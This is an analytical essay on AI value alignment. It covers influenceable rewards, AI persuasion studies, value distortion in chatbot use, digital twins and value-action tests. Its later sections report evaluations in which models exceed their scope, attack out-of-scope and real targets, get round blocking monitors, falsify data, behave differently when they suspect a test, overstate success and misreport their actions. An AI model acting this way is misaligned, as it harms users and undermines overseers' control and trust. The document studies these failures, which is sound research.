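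In the holiday example, Ann's preference stayed the same, and only the machine's record of it could go wrong. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) considers machines that can change the person. In an ordinary model of reinforcement learning, an action changes the situation, s. In the paper's model, an action can also change the person's state of mind, θ. This changes R_θ, the reward function by which she judges what happens. The designers then have to decide which θ's reward function to use in evaluating each step.

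In Carroll and colleagues' main example, a recommender system can show Bob conspiracy theories, which would turn him into a conspiracy theorist. Bob currently rates each showing at −100, but once converted he would rate it at +100. Suppose the system shows him such material three times. The original Bob would rate the whole sequence at −300, and the converted Bob at +300. If Bob instead rates each showing as it happens, and the first one converts him, the total is −100 + 100 + 100 = 100. Doing nothing scores 0, so a system that maximises this total will convert him. Carroll and colleagues argue that recommenders trained to maximise clicks over time have roughly this objective.

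Judging everything by Bob's original values would protect him. But if a man was already a conspiracy theorist when the system first learned his preferences, and he later gave up those beliefs, the same rule would make the system try to convert him back. The rule also fails in the case of Derek, which Carroll and colleagues adapt from Parfit. Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but if his assistant persuades him to become one, he will hate it. By his original values, the assistant should still keep him writing poetry for ever.

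They compare eight possible objectives and find a problem with each.

| Whose judgement counts | What can go wrong |
|---|---|
| The person at each moment | The system gains by making her easier to please |
| The person at the end | Her earlier objections count for nothing |
| The person at the start | The system holds her to values she has outgrown |
| The person she would have been at each moment without the system | It can't help her improve on that course, and may still influence her |
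| The person at each moment, but the system may not alter how her values develop | It may be able to do almost nothing |
| The person at this moment only, ignoring the future | It may use clickbait, which pleases her now and disappoints her later |
| One set of values chosen as correct | Somebody has to choose it, and pursuing it may still change her values |
| Every version of the person she could become, each of whom must find the result at least as good as having no system | It may have to do nothing, as with Bob |

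Developers commonly train AI assistants by asking people to compare responses after reading them. This resembles judging an AI's influence on a person by the values she holds afterwards. If flattery makes a response look better to a reader by the time she finishes it, the training rewards the flattery.

Making a system plan less far ahead doesn't reliably solve the problem either. It would stop the recommender from converting Bob, because the gains arrive only after the first showing. But the gains from clickbait are immediate and the damage comes later, so a system needs to plan further ahead to avoid it.

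Carroll and colleagues use θ for anything that affects how a person judges events, including beliefs, emotions and preferences. This makes the model general, but it doesn't separate changes in beliefs from changes in values, and that distinction matters here. If Bob welcomes conspiracy videos because he now believes false things, one can reject his new ratings by checking the facts, without deciding which of his values are better. Derek may not have been wrong about any fact, so checking facts wouldn't settle whether his ambition or his later misery should count. His case is like that of the woman who would value parenthood only after becoming a parent.

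The ratings alone also don't show whether the influence was desirable. A man who hates his first week of exercise and then loves it could give the same ratings as Bob, and most people would be glad that somebody had pushed him. Carroll and colleagues note that changing the story can make the same influence seem desirable. Their examples are deliberately simple and use no data from real people. The examples also assume that the system knows how a person's values would develop with and without its influence, which nobody knows in practice.

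In a later experiment, *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams and Carroll, 2024) trained language models to win approval from simulated users. The models reliably learned to manipulate and deceive. When only 2% of the users were vulnerable to manipulation, the models learned to identify those users and behaved properly with everyone else. A developer who checked a random sample of conversations could easily miss the manipulation. Because the users were simulated, the experiment can't show how often real products behave this way.

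*Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) addresses which changes in a person a machine should accept by distinguishing legitimate changes in moral preference from illegitimate ones. A developer might give more weight to someone's later decisions if they differ because she has thought the matter through, while random variation calls for methods that ignore noise. Choosing between these responses requires knowing why her decisions changed, which the decisions alone may not show.

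*Constructive Alignment* (2026) treats preferences as something people build through interaction, and proposes constraints on how an AI system may affect them. For example, the system's influence should be bounded, and people should endorse the changes to their preferences on reflection. The paper presents these constraints as one possible set and acknowledges that someone still has to decide which changes count as improvements. It also argues for stricter requirements on systems with more influence, so a companion that remembers years of conversations would need stronger safeguards than a tool someone uses once. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* extends the problem from individuals to populations, in which people also influence each other.

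### Persuasion experiments

How much a system can gain by changing people depends on how easily it can change them. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people. In three of them, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, had a text conversation with an AI system or a human persuader, and then rated it again. Nobody told them which they were talking to. A control group chatted with an AI system about a non-political topic.

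| Persuader | Average movement towards the proposal, compared with the control group |
|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 points |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 points |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 points |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 points |
| Elite debaters, after practising against the AI | 9.7 points |
| AI systems | About 13 points |

The debaters, who included four world champions, had helped to choose the topics, were paid £30 an hour to research them for about eight hours, and could win up to £1,000. Among people who had opposed the proposal, 48% supported it after talking to an AI system, compared with 24% to 34% across the groups of human persuaders.

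Much of the AI's advantage seems to come from how much it can say. Its messages averaged 294 words and arrived almost instantly, while elite debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited AI systems to human speed and length, the systems did no better than the coached debaters. Unrestricted AI systems made about 37 checkable claims per conversation, and restricted ones made about 12. The number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims, and people mostly could not tell which claims were false.

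This suggests that the AI systems changed many people's minds about the facts. Someone can turn against a tax because she has heard that it doesn't work, without caring less about what it was meant to achieve. But the experiments measured only agreement with policies, which depends on both beliefs and values. Hackenburg and colleagues also point out that a long list of claims may persuade people just by making a case look strong.

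In the fourth experiment, participants could give some or all of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. Talking to Claude Opus 4.6 raised the average donation by 21p, and talking to a professional fundraiser raised it by 7p. The researchers had told the model to explain what donations achieve, so the larger donations, too, may reflect a change in beliefs more than in values.

The researchers contacted participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after their conversations. Among the 2,782 people who re-rated the policies, the AI systems' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was indistinguishable from zero. Neither had a detectable effect on a new decision about donating. The follow-up can't show whether people had forgotten the facts or gone back to their old priorities, but most of the change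 was temporary. A temporary change could still matter a great deal if the conversation took place the week before an election, or if people had such conversations every day.

The participants were paid volunteers who usually talked to a stranger for about 15 minutes, and £1 is a small donation. Repeated conversations with a trusted assistant could have larger or more lasting effects, or people might learn to discount what it says.

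*A Crowdsourced Study of ChatBot Influence in Value-Driven Decision Making Scenarios* (2025) comes closer to separating facts from values. Its 336 participants discussed US defence spending with a chatbot. Different versions gave the same accurate facts but framed them in terms of pacifism or economic conservatism, so the facts alone can't explain a difference between the versions. A single conversation shifted people's attitudes. The framing persuaded participants whose values it matched, but those whose values it clashed with tended to move the opposite way.

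The backfire is some evidence that people had settled values on the subject before the conversation and used them to judge what the chatbot said, because otherwise a clash shouldn't have made much difference. But the study covered one issue and measured attitudes to spending, so it can't show that anyone's underlying values changed.

*Deflecting the Value Compass* (2026) measured values more directly. In each of three rounds, its 200 participants read a dilemma in which someone wanted advice, wrote a reply, and filled in a questionnaire about their own values. In the second round, some discussed the dilemma with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini before replying, while a control group read a fixed AI-written response. The study reports that these conversations temporarily shifted people's priorities towards personal concerns.

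The control group also read AI-written advice, so the comparison isolates the effect of conversation and can't show the effect of AI advice as a whole. One would also expect a temporary shift if the discussion brought certain concerns to mind just before the questionnaire. Prices moved people's valuations in a similar way in some of the laboratory experiments on shaping. An assistant that measured someone's values straight after talking to her could record the effect of the conversation as her considered view.

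### Beliefs and value judgements in real conversations

Sharma and colleagues, some of whom work at Anthropic, looked for such effects outside the laboratory by analysing 1.5 million conversations people had with Anthropic's assistant, Claude, during one week in December 2025. Software removed private details, and another Claude model rated the conversations.

Their definitions separate beliefs from values. In one example, someone is deciding whether to support a development that would clear a forest. An assistant could distort her beliefs by misleading her into thinking the forest is degraded scrubland. It could distort her value judgement by pressuring her to put economic needs above protecting the forest, contrary to her own values. Or it could distort her action by writing a public comment for her that misrepresents her position.

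A transcript rarely shows what someone truly values, so the researchers mostly measured potential, meaning how far a conversation made each kind of distortion possible. They also looked for signs that distortion had happened, such as regret or actions based on false beliefs.

| Kind of distortion | Conversations with severe potential | Conversations with signs that it happened |
|---|---|---|
| Beliefs about reality | 0.076% | 0.048% |
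| Value judgements | Between 0.01% and 0.1% | None detected |
| Actions | Between 0.01% and 0.1% | 0.018% |

These shares are small, but if a chatbot had 100 million conversations a day, 0.076% of them would be 76,000. In cases of severe belief distortion, the assistant usually agreed with what the user already thought, such as that intelligence agencies were following her or that she was a prophet, and the conversations tended to escalate. Users who asked for moral verdicts, such as whether a partner was abusive or whether they themselves were in the wrong, tended to keep asking for reassurance about the same situation.

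The finding that nobody's value judgements were distorted is much weaker than it looks, because the method could detect a distortion only if the user recognised it and said so in the same conversation. A user who had adopted the assistant's view of her marriage, for example, would see nothing to report. The classifier evidently did find signs of distorted value judgements in a separate sample of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or down, since the researchers reported ratings for such conversations.

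The two categories also overlap. If an assistant calls a user's boyfriend a narcissist, that could be an unsupported diagnosis or a moral verdict, and such remarks appear under both headings. The scale for value judgements mainly measures how much a user relies on the assistant's verdicts. Suppose a woman asks whether she was wrong to shout at her son, and the assistant tells her what she would have concluded anyway. She may score as highly as someone whose judgement the assistant has changed. The study is therefore better evidence about misleading beliefs and people handing over their judgement than about changes in their values.

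Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that their figures aren't precise. On a four-step scale from none to severe, more than 95% of the model's ratings fell within one step of a human's, but one step can separate moderate from severe.

Users gave a thumbs up more often than average to conversations with moderate or severe potential for any of the three distortions. They also liked conversations in which they had apparently adopted false beliefs. They gave lower ratings than average to conversations that showed signs of distorted values or actions, but regret was one of those signs, so low ratings are to be expected.

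This pattern resembles what Williams and Carroll found with simulated users, because a system trained on approval would have little reason to avoid such conversations. Sharma and colleagues tested a preference model that Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. They used 360 made-up prompts that invited an assistant to take over the user's judgement. Choosing the responses the preference model scored highest did not much change how likely the assistant was to take over.

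The study assumes that people have authentic values, which each person must discover for herself. This assumption fits cases where a user sends a message the assistant wrote and later says, "it wasn't me". It is harder to apply when someone asks an assistant about a problem she has never thought about. If she forms her view during the conversation, she may have no earlier value for the assistant to distort, yet it could influence her more than it would influence someone who already had firm opinions.

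### Assistants that help people work out what they want

People often want help with this kind of decision, and some researchers have built assistants to give it. Their tests so far provide more evidence about whether people like the help than about whether it leads them to the right answer.

Researchers can measure exactly how well a model learns a user's preferences if they assign those preferences themselves, as they do when they give tokens an induced value. In *Do LLMs Recognize Your Latent Preferences?* (2025), one AI agent plays a user with hidden preferences, the model under test asks it questions, and a third agent judges how well the result fits those preferences. The tasks range from a game of Twenty Questions to writing a summary that suits the user. But the test assumes that the preferences exist before the conversation starts, and treats each question as a way of ruling out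 possibilities. A model could do well on it and still lead real people towards answers they wouldn't otherwise have given.

*AI and My Values* (2026) studied how real people experience an AI system's portrait of their values, and did not measure whether the portrait was accurate. Participants chatted casually with a bot called Day over several weeks. In two-hour interviews, they then examined the portrait the system had drawn from those chats, its attempts to answer questions in their voice, and the reasons it gave. A participant's agreement is some evidence of accuracy, since she knows a good deal about herself. But she might also accept a portrait vague enough to fit most people, or start to see herself in the terms it offers.

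The stakes are higher in advance care planning, in which people record what medical treatment they would want if they could no longer speak for themselves. *PreCare* (2025) describes a planning tool that its designers tested with and without AI assistants. Participants wrote significantly more with the assistants. They also preferred that version for exploring their values, making their knowledge more complete and feeling confident in their decisions. One participant said the assistant raised perspectives they hadn't considered and helped them understand their own values. Two preferred to work without the assistants.

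More words and more confidence don't show that the plans were closer to what people wanted. Participants also felt better informed, so some may have changed their plans because they learned what a treatment involves rather than because they discovered a preference, and the ratings can't distinguish the two. A new perspective from an assistant may help someone notice what she already cared about, or it may give her a new concern.

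A trial could test for this in the same way as experiments that serve people the same drink at different prices. It would randomly assign people to assistants that give the same medical facts but start with different questions, such as one about independence and one about time with family. If the groups' plans differed, and still differed months later without an assistant, the opening question would have affected how some of them would be treated at the end of their lives.

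Leaving people alone wouldn't avoid the problem. A man who has never thought about life on a ventilator may have no preference that an assistant could change. If he makes no plan, his doctors and relatives will have to decide for him, with even less evidence of what he would want.

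## Tests of what language models know about human values and how they act

An assistant that helps someone plan their medical care needs to know what people tend to care about and to act on that knowledge even when nobody is checking. A system can infer people's values well without adopting any of them, so doing well on tests of one ability is little evidence of the other. Language models can now answer ordinary moral questions sensibly, but researchers disagree about how reassuring that is.

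### The genie that knows but doesn't care

In Eliezer Yudkowsky's essay *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes*, a man uses a wish-granting machine to get his mother out of a burning building. He specifies only that she end up further from the centre, which the machine could achieve by throwing her out. The machine also has a regret button and avoids outcomes in which the user presses that button. In one version, a burning beam crushes the man before he can reach the button, which counts as a success under the machine's rule.

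Some readers concluded that a machine would struggle to understand what people want. Yudkowsky and his colleagues Nate Soares and Rob Bensinger, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), reply that they always expected a very capable machine to understand human values. They thought the hard part would be getting it to care about those values.

Bensinger argues that programmers have to give a system its goal before they fully understand human values. The system may later become clever enough to work out what they meant, but it will still pursue the goal they wrote, because that goal gives it no reason to switch. MIRI's technical agenda compares this with how people regard evolution. They know that evolution made sex pleasant because it led to reproduction, but they don't conclude that contraception is wrong. This is Hume's view that a belief alone doesn't motivate anyone, applied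 to machines. Armstrong's chocolate-bar machine also illustrates the gap between knowing what people value and being motivated by it.

In *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*, Matthew Barnett (2023) accepts that a system can understand human values without caring about them. But he says MIRI also expected trouble with a separate problem, producing a function people could use to find out how good any outcome is. A system that merely understands human values doesn't provide this, because it might lie or stay silent. Barnett thinks GPT-4 came close to providing it, because people could describe an outcome and get a judgement about as good as an average person's. Designers could then, in principle, use those judgements as the goal of another system.

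His evidence that MIRI expected this to be hard includes a 2016 paper in which Soares wrote that safely extracting preferences from a model of a human would be "no easy task". Soares also said in a talk that the enchanted broom in *Fantasia* is a fairly realistic picture of AI. Mickey Mouse tells the broom only to fill a cauldron, and it floods the room. Bensinger has acknowledged that he and Yudkowsky didn't expect machines to handle language so well so early. This early progress matters for the argument about timing, because designers can now use a model's understanding of human values while they are still deciding what a more powerful system should aim at.

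A critic could answer that sensible judgements about ordinary outcomes aren't enough. Suppose a model rates a million plans and makes only one mistake, giving a disastrous plan the highest rating. A check of a random sample would probably miss the mistake, but a system that searched for the highest-rated plan would choose the disaster every time. Barnett thinks it unreasonable to demand better judgement than an ordinary person's. He points out that in Yudkowsky's essay, the judgements missing from the wish are ones the man himself would have made. His reading of the essay seems right, but the danger remains because a powerful search would exploit an ordinary person's mistakes too. So whether a model's judgement is good enough depends on how hard another system will search for outcomes that score well.

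About a year later, Barnett restated his main point. He said people around 2015 had feared machines that would follow a flawed goal to a disastrous extreme, whereas current models usually carry out instructions as the user meant them. This is a claim about what models do, so researchers can test it without deciding whether a model cares about anything the way a person does. The test of whether a model has adopted a value is whether it keeps acting on that value in unfamiliar situations, including when ignoring it would help finish the task.

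### Common values and one person's values

Barnett compared GPT-4's judgement with an average person's, which doesn't test whether a model knows the values of a particular person, such as the man planning his medical care. Researchers test a model's knowledge of individuals by building digital twins. They give a language model one person's answers to many questions, ask it to answer further questions as that person would, and compare its answers with the person's own.

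The largest public dataset for building digital twins of individual people, *Twin-2K-500* (2025), contains answers from 2,058 Americans to over 500 questions. The first twins built from it were 71.7% accurate on questions the model hadn't seen. *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* (2026) puts this at about 87.7% of the accuracy people reach when they answer the same questions twice, which implies that people match their own earlier answers about 82% of the time.

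Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, invited the same people to take part in 19 new studies that measured 164 outcomes, from views on hiring algorithms to willingness to share a news article. They also gave the model less information about each person, or none, a comparison that the first tests had lacked.

| What the model had to go on | Accuracy | Correlation with people's own answers |
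|---|---|---|
| No model, random answers | 0.629 | 0.001 |
| Nothing about the person | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| 14 facts such as age, income and religion | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| Answers to over 500 questions | 0.748 | 0.197 |

Accuracy here is 1 minus the average error as a share of the scale's range. This measure can mislead. Suppose five people rate a policy 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 on a scale from 1 to 7. Guessing 3 for everyone gives an average error of 1.2 points and an accuracy of 0.80, even though it doesn't distinguish between the people at all. Guessing 3, 4, 5, 6 and 7 puts all five in the right order but gives an accuracy of only 0.67. Correlation measures whether the guesses are higher for people who rate the policy higher.

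Most of the model's accuracy came from general knowledge of how people answer. Without any personal information, its improvement over random answers was 88% as large as with all the information. More than 500 of a person's answers did not significantly improve on the accuracy it reached with 14 demographic facts. They did raise the correlation, but a correlation of 0.197 accounts for only about 4% of the variation between people.

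These models therefore predicted common attitudes better than they predicted one person's own. Even their predictions of common attitudes were rough. The twins' average answer differed significantly from the people's average on 64% of the outcomes, and Peng and colleagues calculate that it was about as good an estimate as asking ten people would give. An assistant with this kind of knowledge might predict fairly well what men of the patient's age and religion usually want, but it could easily be wrong about the patient himself.

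Interviews have given better results. *Synthetic Personalities* (2026) describes twins built from long interviews. They scored 0.83 of people's own consistency on the General Social Survey, compared with 0.74 for twins based only on demographics. Adding survey answers raised the score to 0.86, but the twins scored only 0.66 on economic games. Peng and colleagues caution that the interview transcripts aren't public, so nobody else can check how much the interviews overlapped with the test questions. If a woman has told an interviewer what she thinks of gun control, predicting her answer to a question about guns requires little insight into her values.

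Some of the errors may come from models not making full use of the information they already have. *From Survey Histories to Interpretable Digital Twins* (2026) tested how well a newer model, gpt-5.4-nano, predicted people's responses to product prices. Replacing each person's full survey transcript with a learned summary of the relevant evidence raised the share of exactly correct predictions from 57% to 62% in one survey round and from 56% to 63% in another.

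*Structuring Survey Histories for LLM Digital Twins* (2026) divides a person's answers into three profiles: her background and knowledge, how she approaches choices, and what she prefers. These resemble the beliefs, planner and reward function that are separated in mathematical work on inferring values. Researchers can leave out one profile at a time to see which ones help predict her answers. However, as Armstrong and Mindermann showed, good predictions wouldn't prove that the preference profile was correct.

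A correlation can be low even when the model has missed nothing. If a woman forms her view of hiring algorithms only when surveyed, as preference construction implies, her earlier answers may contain nothing that predicts it. Researchers could check by asking people the new questions twice. If a person's two answers hardly agree, that person may have no settled value for a model to predict.

All of these tests measure value inference. A company could use an accurate digital twin of a woman to find the highest price she would pay.

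### Stated values and chosen actions

The easiest way to look for a model's own values is to give it a questionnaire. The answers may reflect any values that guide the model's behaviour, but a model can also score well because it learned from its training text which answers people approve of, and its answers may change with the wording of the questions.

Shen, Clark and Mitra (2025), in *Mind the Value-Action Gap*, compared models' stated values with their choices. They combined 12 countries with 11 topics, such as health and religion, to make 132 settings, and used 56 values from a standard psychological list. In one task, a model rated its agreement with each value in each setting. In the other, it chose between two short descriptions of behaviour, one expressing the value and one going against it. They used eight wordings of each question and averaged the answers.

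For example, GPT-4o-mini disagreed with the value of social power when the setting was health in Nigeria but then chose an action that expressed it. One such action in the dataset reads, in part, "I make decisions for my family about which health care provider to visit".

Shen and colleagues scored how well models' stated values matched the actions the models chose, on a scale from 0 to 1. GPT-4o-mini scored highest at 0.564, and GPT-3.5-turbo scored lowest at 0.179. Several models scored lower for African and Asian countries than for Europe and North America. The researchers conclude that stated values poorly predict the actions models choose.

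The scores make the gap look larger than it was. GPT-4o-mini's choice conflicted with its statement in 1,144 of 7,392 cases, or 15%. The score is much lower than 85% because of how it works:

score = 2b / (2b + m)

Here m is the number of mismatches and b is the number of cases in which the model rejected the value both times. The formula excludes cases in which it endorsed the value both times. If the score covers all the cases together, b is about 740, and the model was also consistent in roughly 5,500 of the excluded cases. The result does show that its rejections were unreliable, since when it rejected a value in one task, it rejected it in both only about two times in five.

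Some mismatches may reflect problems with the materials. People from the relevant cultures checked a sample of the actions and judged that 88% correctly expressed the intended position. Someone could also reasonably dislike social power but think it fine to choose a doctor for the family. The lower scores for Uganda or the Philippines might reflect larger gaps in the models' knowledge of life there.

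The "actions" were also only text, so the model booked no appointment and gave up nothing by its choice. The design can show whether a model's answers stay consistent when the question changes form, but it doesn't clearly show that the model lacks knowledge of a value or that it hasn't adopted one. A closer test would be to ask a model in one session what a user would want it to do, and in another to give it a real task in which doing something else was easier.

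*Utility Engineering* (2025) tests whether a model's choices are consistent with one another. It asks models which outcomes they prefer, calculates utilities from the answers, and concludes that language models have coherent value systems that emerge during training and do more than repeat biases from that training. If so, developers would need to find out what those values are, since nobody chose them. The paper also examines models' political values, the rates at which they would trade one good for another, and ways to change their utilities.

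Coherence of this kind is unlikely to arise by chance when there are many outcomes. If a model chose between every pair by tossing a coin, its choices would form a consistent ranking three times in four with three outcomes, but only about once in ten million times with ten.

However, the ranking might not reflect the model's values. A model that always chose the outcome with the shorter description would also rank outcomes coherently. Researchers can rule out such explanations by rewording the outcomes, swapping their order, and letting the model say that it has no preference. Even if a ranking passes these checks, the model might produce it only when asked to choose, as the students in the wine-pricing experiment may have done.

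A model that consistently prefers one outcome in a questionnaire may not pursue it, so researchers still need to check whether it works towards that outcome when given tools and a task. Even if it does, the values it has adopted may not be the ones people hold. It could, for example, consistently misjudge how much a stranger's life is worth.

### Giving a model the missing information

Newer tests have models work in simulated offices, laboratories and computer networks. A model that does something it shouldn't may not have known that anyone would object, or may have known and done it anyway. One way to tell which is to inform the model that people would object and see whether its behaviour changes, much as Needham and colleagues gave people facts about wetlands before asking what they would pay.

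OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports several comparisons of this kind. Some come from OpenAI's own tests, and others from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) and the evaluation company Apollo Research. GPT-5.6 Sol is the earlier OpenAI model used for comparison.

| Simulated work and model | Information added | Unwanted behaviour without it | Unwanted behaviour with it |
|---|---|---|---|
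| Office tasks, GPT-5.6 Sol | When to ask the user for approval | 18.8% | 8.0% |
| Office tasks, GPT-6 Astra | When to ask the user for approval | 3.4% | 3.0% |
| Hard security problems, GPT-6 Astra | That the internet is out of bounds | 12.0% | 0.4% |
| Research on the welfare of AI models, GPT-6 Astra | What harm false data would do | 0.17% | 0% |

The office tasks had ambiguous instructions and easily confused files, but each could be completed safely. Telling Sol when to ask for approval cut its unauthorised transactions from 38% of the relevant tests to 7%, so many of them had happened because nobody had told it to check first. The same instruction made little difference to Astra, which OpenAI had trained to be careful with consequential actions. A missing instruction can't explain Astra's remaining failures, but the model may have confused two similar files, which would look much like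 disregard for the user.

In the AISI test, Astra faced difficult security problems after earlier attempts had failed, and internet access appeared to have been left on by accident. In 60 of 499 runs, it attacked simulated targets outside the exercise, for example by trying to slip malicious code into an open-source project. When the instructions ruled out using the internet more explicitly, it did so in 2 of 500 runs.

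The best evidence of missing adoption in these tests comes from a set of Astra runs chosen because they were more likely to go wrong. The model's written reasoning in these runs always covered what was in scope. Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns* reports AISI's finding that the model sometimes concluded that an action was out of scope and took it anyway, on the grounds that it was harmless or that nothing explicitly forbade it. In those cases the model had worked out the limit the evaluators intended, so missing knowledge does not explain its actions.

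It also suggests that Astra had adopted explicit bans as binding, since it nearly always obeyed them, but often didn't treat the evaluators' evident wishes the same way. Similarly, a builder may understand that you would object to his borrowing your car, but take it because you never said he couldn't. Telling him not to would work, but you would have to think of every such ban in advance.

Astra tried to ask for permission in 81% of the runs AISI describes, which indicates that it had registered the need for it. But in 27% it went ahead after receiving only automated messages, and in some of these cases it recognised in its reasoning that the messages were automated.

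Eastern Eye reports that AISI later found a higher rate, with Astra completing an attack in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for Sol and none for GPT-5.5 in a smaller set of tests. These figures seem to come from a different set of runs. AISI had switched off OpenAI's usual safeguards for these tests, so the figures describe the model's tendencies, not what an ordinary user would encounter.

Astra's factual beliefs might still explain its attacks, because it often considered that its surroundings might be simulated and sometimes spotted errors in the simulation. If it attacked only when it had correctly worked out that no real person was involved, its behaviour is much weaker evidence of how it would treat real people. AISI is running further experiments on this. But it also notes that in earlier security incidents, other companies' models wrongly described parts of the real world as simulated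 before doing things they weren't allowed to do. So a model that harms people only when it thinks they aren't real can still harm real people by mistake.

Astra's failures in Apollo's test look more like the result of missing knowledge. In simulated research on the welfare of AI models, Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs, compared with 36 of 100 for Sol. When the instructions explained the harm that inaccurate data would do, Astra falsified labels in none of 20,000 runs, compared with the 34 expected at the earlier rate. The explanation gave Astra facts about consequences, so the change is what one would expect from a model that already aimed to avoid such harm.

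The explanation may also have made the exercise look more like a test. Astra's reasoning mentioned being evaluated in 41% of samples at one high setting for reasoning length, and in 51% at the maximum setting. Apollo therefore doesn't regard the low rates of misbehaviour as substantial evidence about the model either way. Ignorance of the harm also can't explain why Astra sometimes repeated its false claims or withheld corrections when questioned afterwards.

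### Following a rule and finishing the job

One of OpenAI's other tests begins after a second model has blocked a command as unsafe and told the working model not to try anything substantially similar. At maximum reasoning effort, Sol tried to get round the refusal in 5% of runs, mostly by sending a similar command, while Astra never did. Sol had just received the rule, so it wasn't unaware of it, but it may have judged some of the new commands to be different enough. In 0.3% of runs it exploited gaps in the blocking system, which is harder to explain as a misunderstanding.

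When the barrier was an ordinary error message, such as a denial of access, Sol looked for another way to do the task in 64% of runs and Astra in 19%. This result is more ambiguous because looking for another way may be sensible, as when a woman finds the front door of her office locked and tries the side door. The test partly measures whether a model guesses which barriers its developers regard as warnings.

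A third test followed an incident in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a security evaluation. OpenAI gave models very hard problems and planted a forbidden shortcut in the surrounding system. Sol mounted a substantial attack on the shortcut in 55.4% of runs, and Astra in none. OpenAI says it had penalised cheating in other tasks but didn't build training exercises to target this test, so the result is some evidence that the training carried over to a new situation. But the shortcut involved only two planted services, and Astra did attack targets outside its task in AISI's simulations.

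OpenAI also reports that it trains models on the Model Spec, its statement of how they should behave, by having them work through many examples of how the principles apply. This training both teaches a model what the rules mean and rewards it for following them, so an improved score can't show how much the model learned about the rules and how much it learned to follow them.

To estimate how Astra would behave in everyday work, OpenAI replayed 54,218 programming tasks that its staff had given to earlier models. A monitoring system flagged 34 of Astra's responses for behaviour that a user would probably not expect and would strongly object to, compared with 73 of Sol's. It flagged milder problems, such as overstated success, in 13.6% of Astra's tasks and 19.5% of Sol's. References to a possible evaluation appeared more often in Astra's reasoning than in Sol's, but the difference in serious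 flags remained when OpenAI excluded tasks with such references from either model.

In one of the serious cases, a user asked Astra to find out why people were getting duplicate notifications. Astra took a secret key from a running service and used it to read messages on Slack, an office chat system. In another, a user asked for emergency changes to go live directly from an unreviewed version of the code, and Astra altered a safeguard that prevented this. The second action is easier to defend, because the user had asked for something the safeguard didn't allow, and it is debatable whose wishes Astra should have followed.

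OpenAI attributes most such behaviour to eagerness to finish and to reading instructions as allowing anything not clearly prohibited. AISI found the same pattern. Both sides in the dispute over Barnett's argument can find support in these results. Serious flags were rare, which fits his claim that models usually do what people mean. But the failures resemble those of the broom, which pursued its task past limits that Mickey hadn't mentioned. Unlike the broom, which had no idea of those limits, Astra could often state them.

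AISI has also tested whether models deliberately sabotage safety research. Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026), in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, describe simulations in which a model works as a research assistant in an AI company and has opportunities to do so. They tested four models and could read the full reasoning of the three made by Anthropic, but not of GPT-5. The reasoning can help show whether a model spoiled an experiment by mistake or on purpose, but only settles the question if it reflects what produced the action. In later tests with the same methods, AISI found no case in which Astra sabotaged research without prompting.

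### An incident on the live internet

In late July 2026, agents that were supposed to attack a simulated network in UK AISI's evaluations took action against real people and organisations, but did not succeed. UK AISI reviewed 122 runs and found 19 actions beyond the limits of the test, in 10 runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, in nine of its 43 runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs.

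Because these actions affected the real world, the incident is better evidence of what agents might do outside the laboratory than a simulation would be. But it is poor evidence of why the agents acted as they did. According to OpenAI, the instructions listed the networks the agents could attack and named several systems as out of scope. AISI had switched on internet access so that the agents could download tools, but nobody had told the agents explicitly what else they could or couldn't use it for. AISI identified this as a possible contributing cause. In the simulated tests of Astra, an explicit statement about the internet removed nearly all similar behaviour, though a different model might not have responded the same way.

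In the most serious case, Mythos 5 created an account on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, and tried to persuade the maintainer of an open-source project to help with its attack. AISI's technical report, which the programmer Simon Willison quotes, leaves open how far the model recognised that it was dealing with real people, and no other public evidence settles the question. If it thought the maintainer was part of the exercise, it was wrong about a fact, but if it knew he was real and deceived him anyway, it hadn't adopted a value that it could certainly have described.

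### The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI said it had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" on staying within its scope and authorisation, or on telling users what work it had done (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*). It tended to exceed its permissions without checking back, and in some tests it didn't accurately disclose its actions.

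The two faults may have different explanations. A model that exceeds its scope may have misunderstood how much the user had authorised. A misunderstanding of what users want doesn't explain a false report of the model's own actions, because almost any current model can say that users want to know what it did. The model might still have lost track of a long task and made an honest error. OpenAI made such an error less likely in a simple test of earlier models. The task needed a search tool that wasn't available, and the model only had to admit this in its final message. At maximum effort, Sol failed to do so ten times as often as GPT-6 Astra. A model that has just found that it can't search, and writes as though nothing were wrong, is unlikely to have been confused by a complicated task or unaware of what users want.

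Nobody outside OpenAI can say whether GPT-6.1 failed in this way. The Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* reports that it did worse than its predecessor on two safety evaluations, without naming them. The reported results show that a newer model can be less reliable than the one before it, even in the same family, but not whether the newer model knew less about what users wanted or gave their wishes less weight.

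The model had improved in another respect. It was less likely to stop before finishing a task, according to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*, which also says that Jain described the balance between persistence and staying within scope as difficult to get right. Users want an assistant that keeps going when a program crashes but stops when a colleague has locked a file on purpose. A model could know this and have learned to respect both wishes to some extent, and still go wrong because training had given too much weight to finishing.
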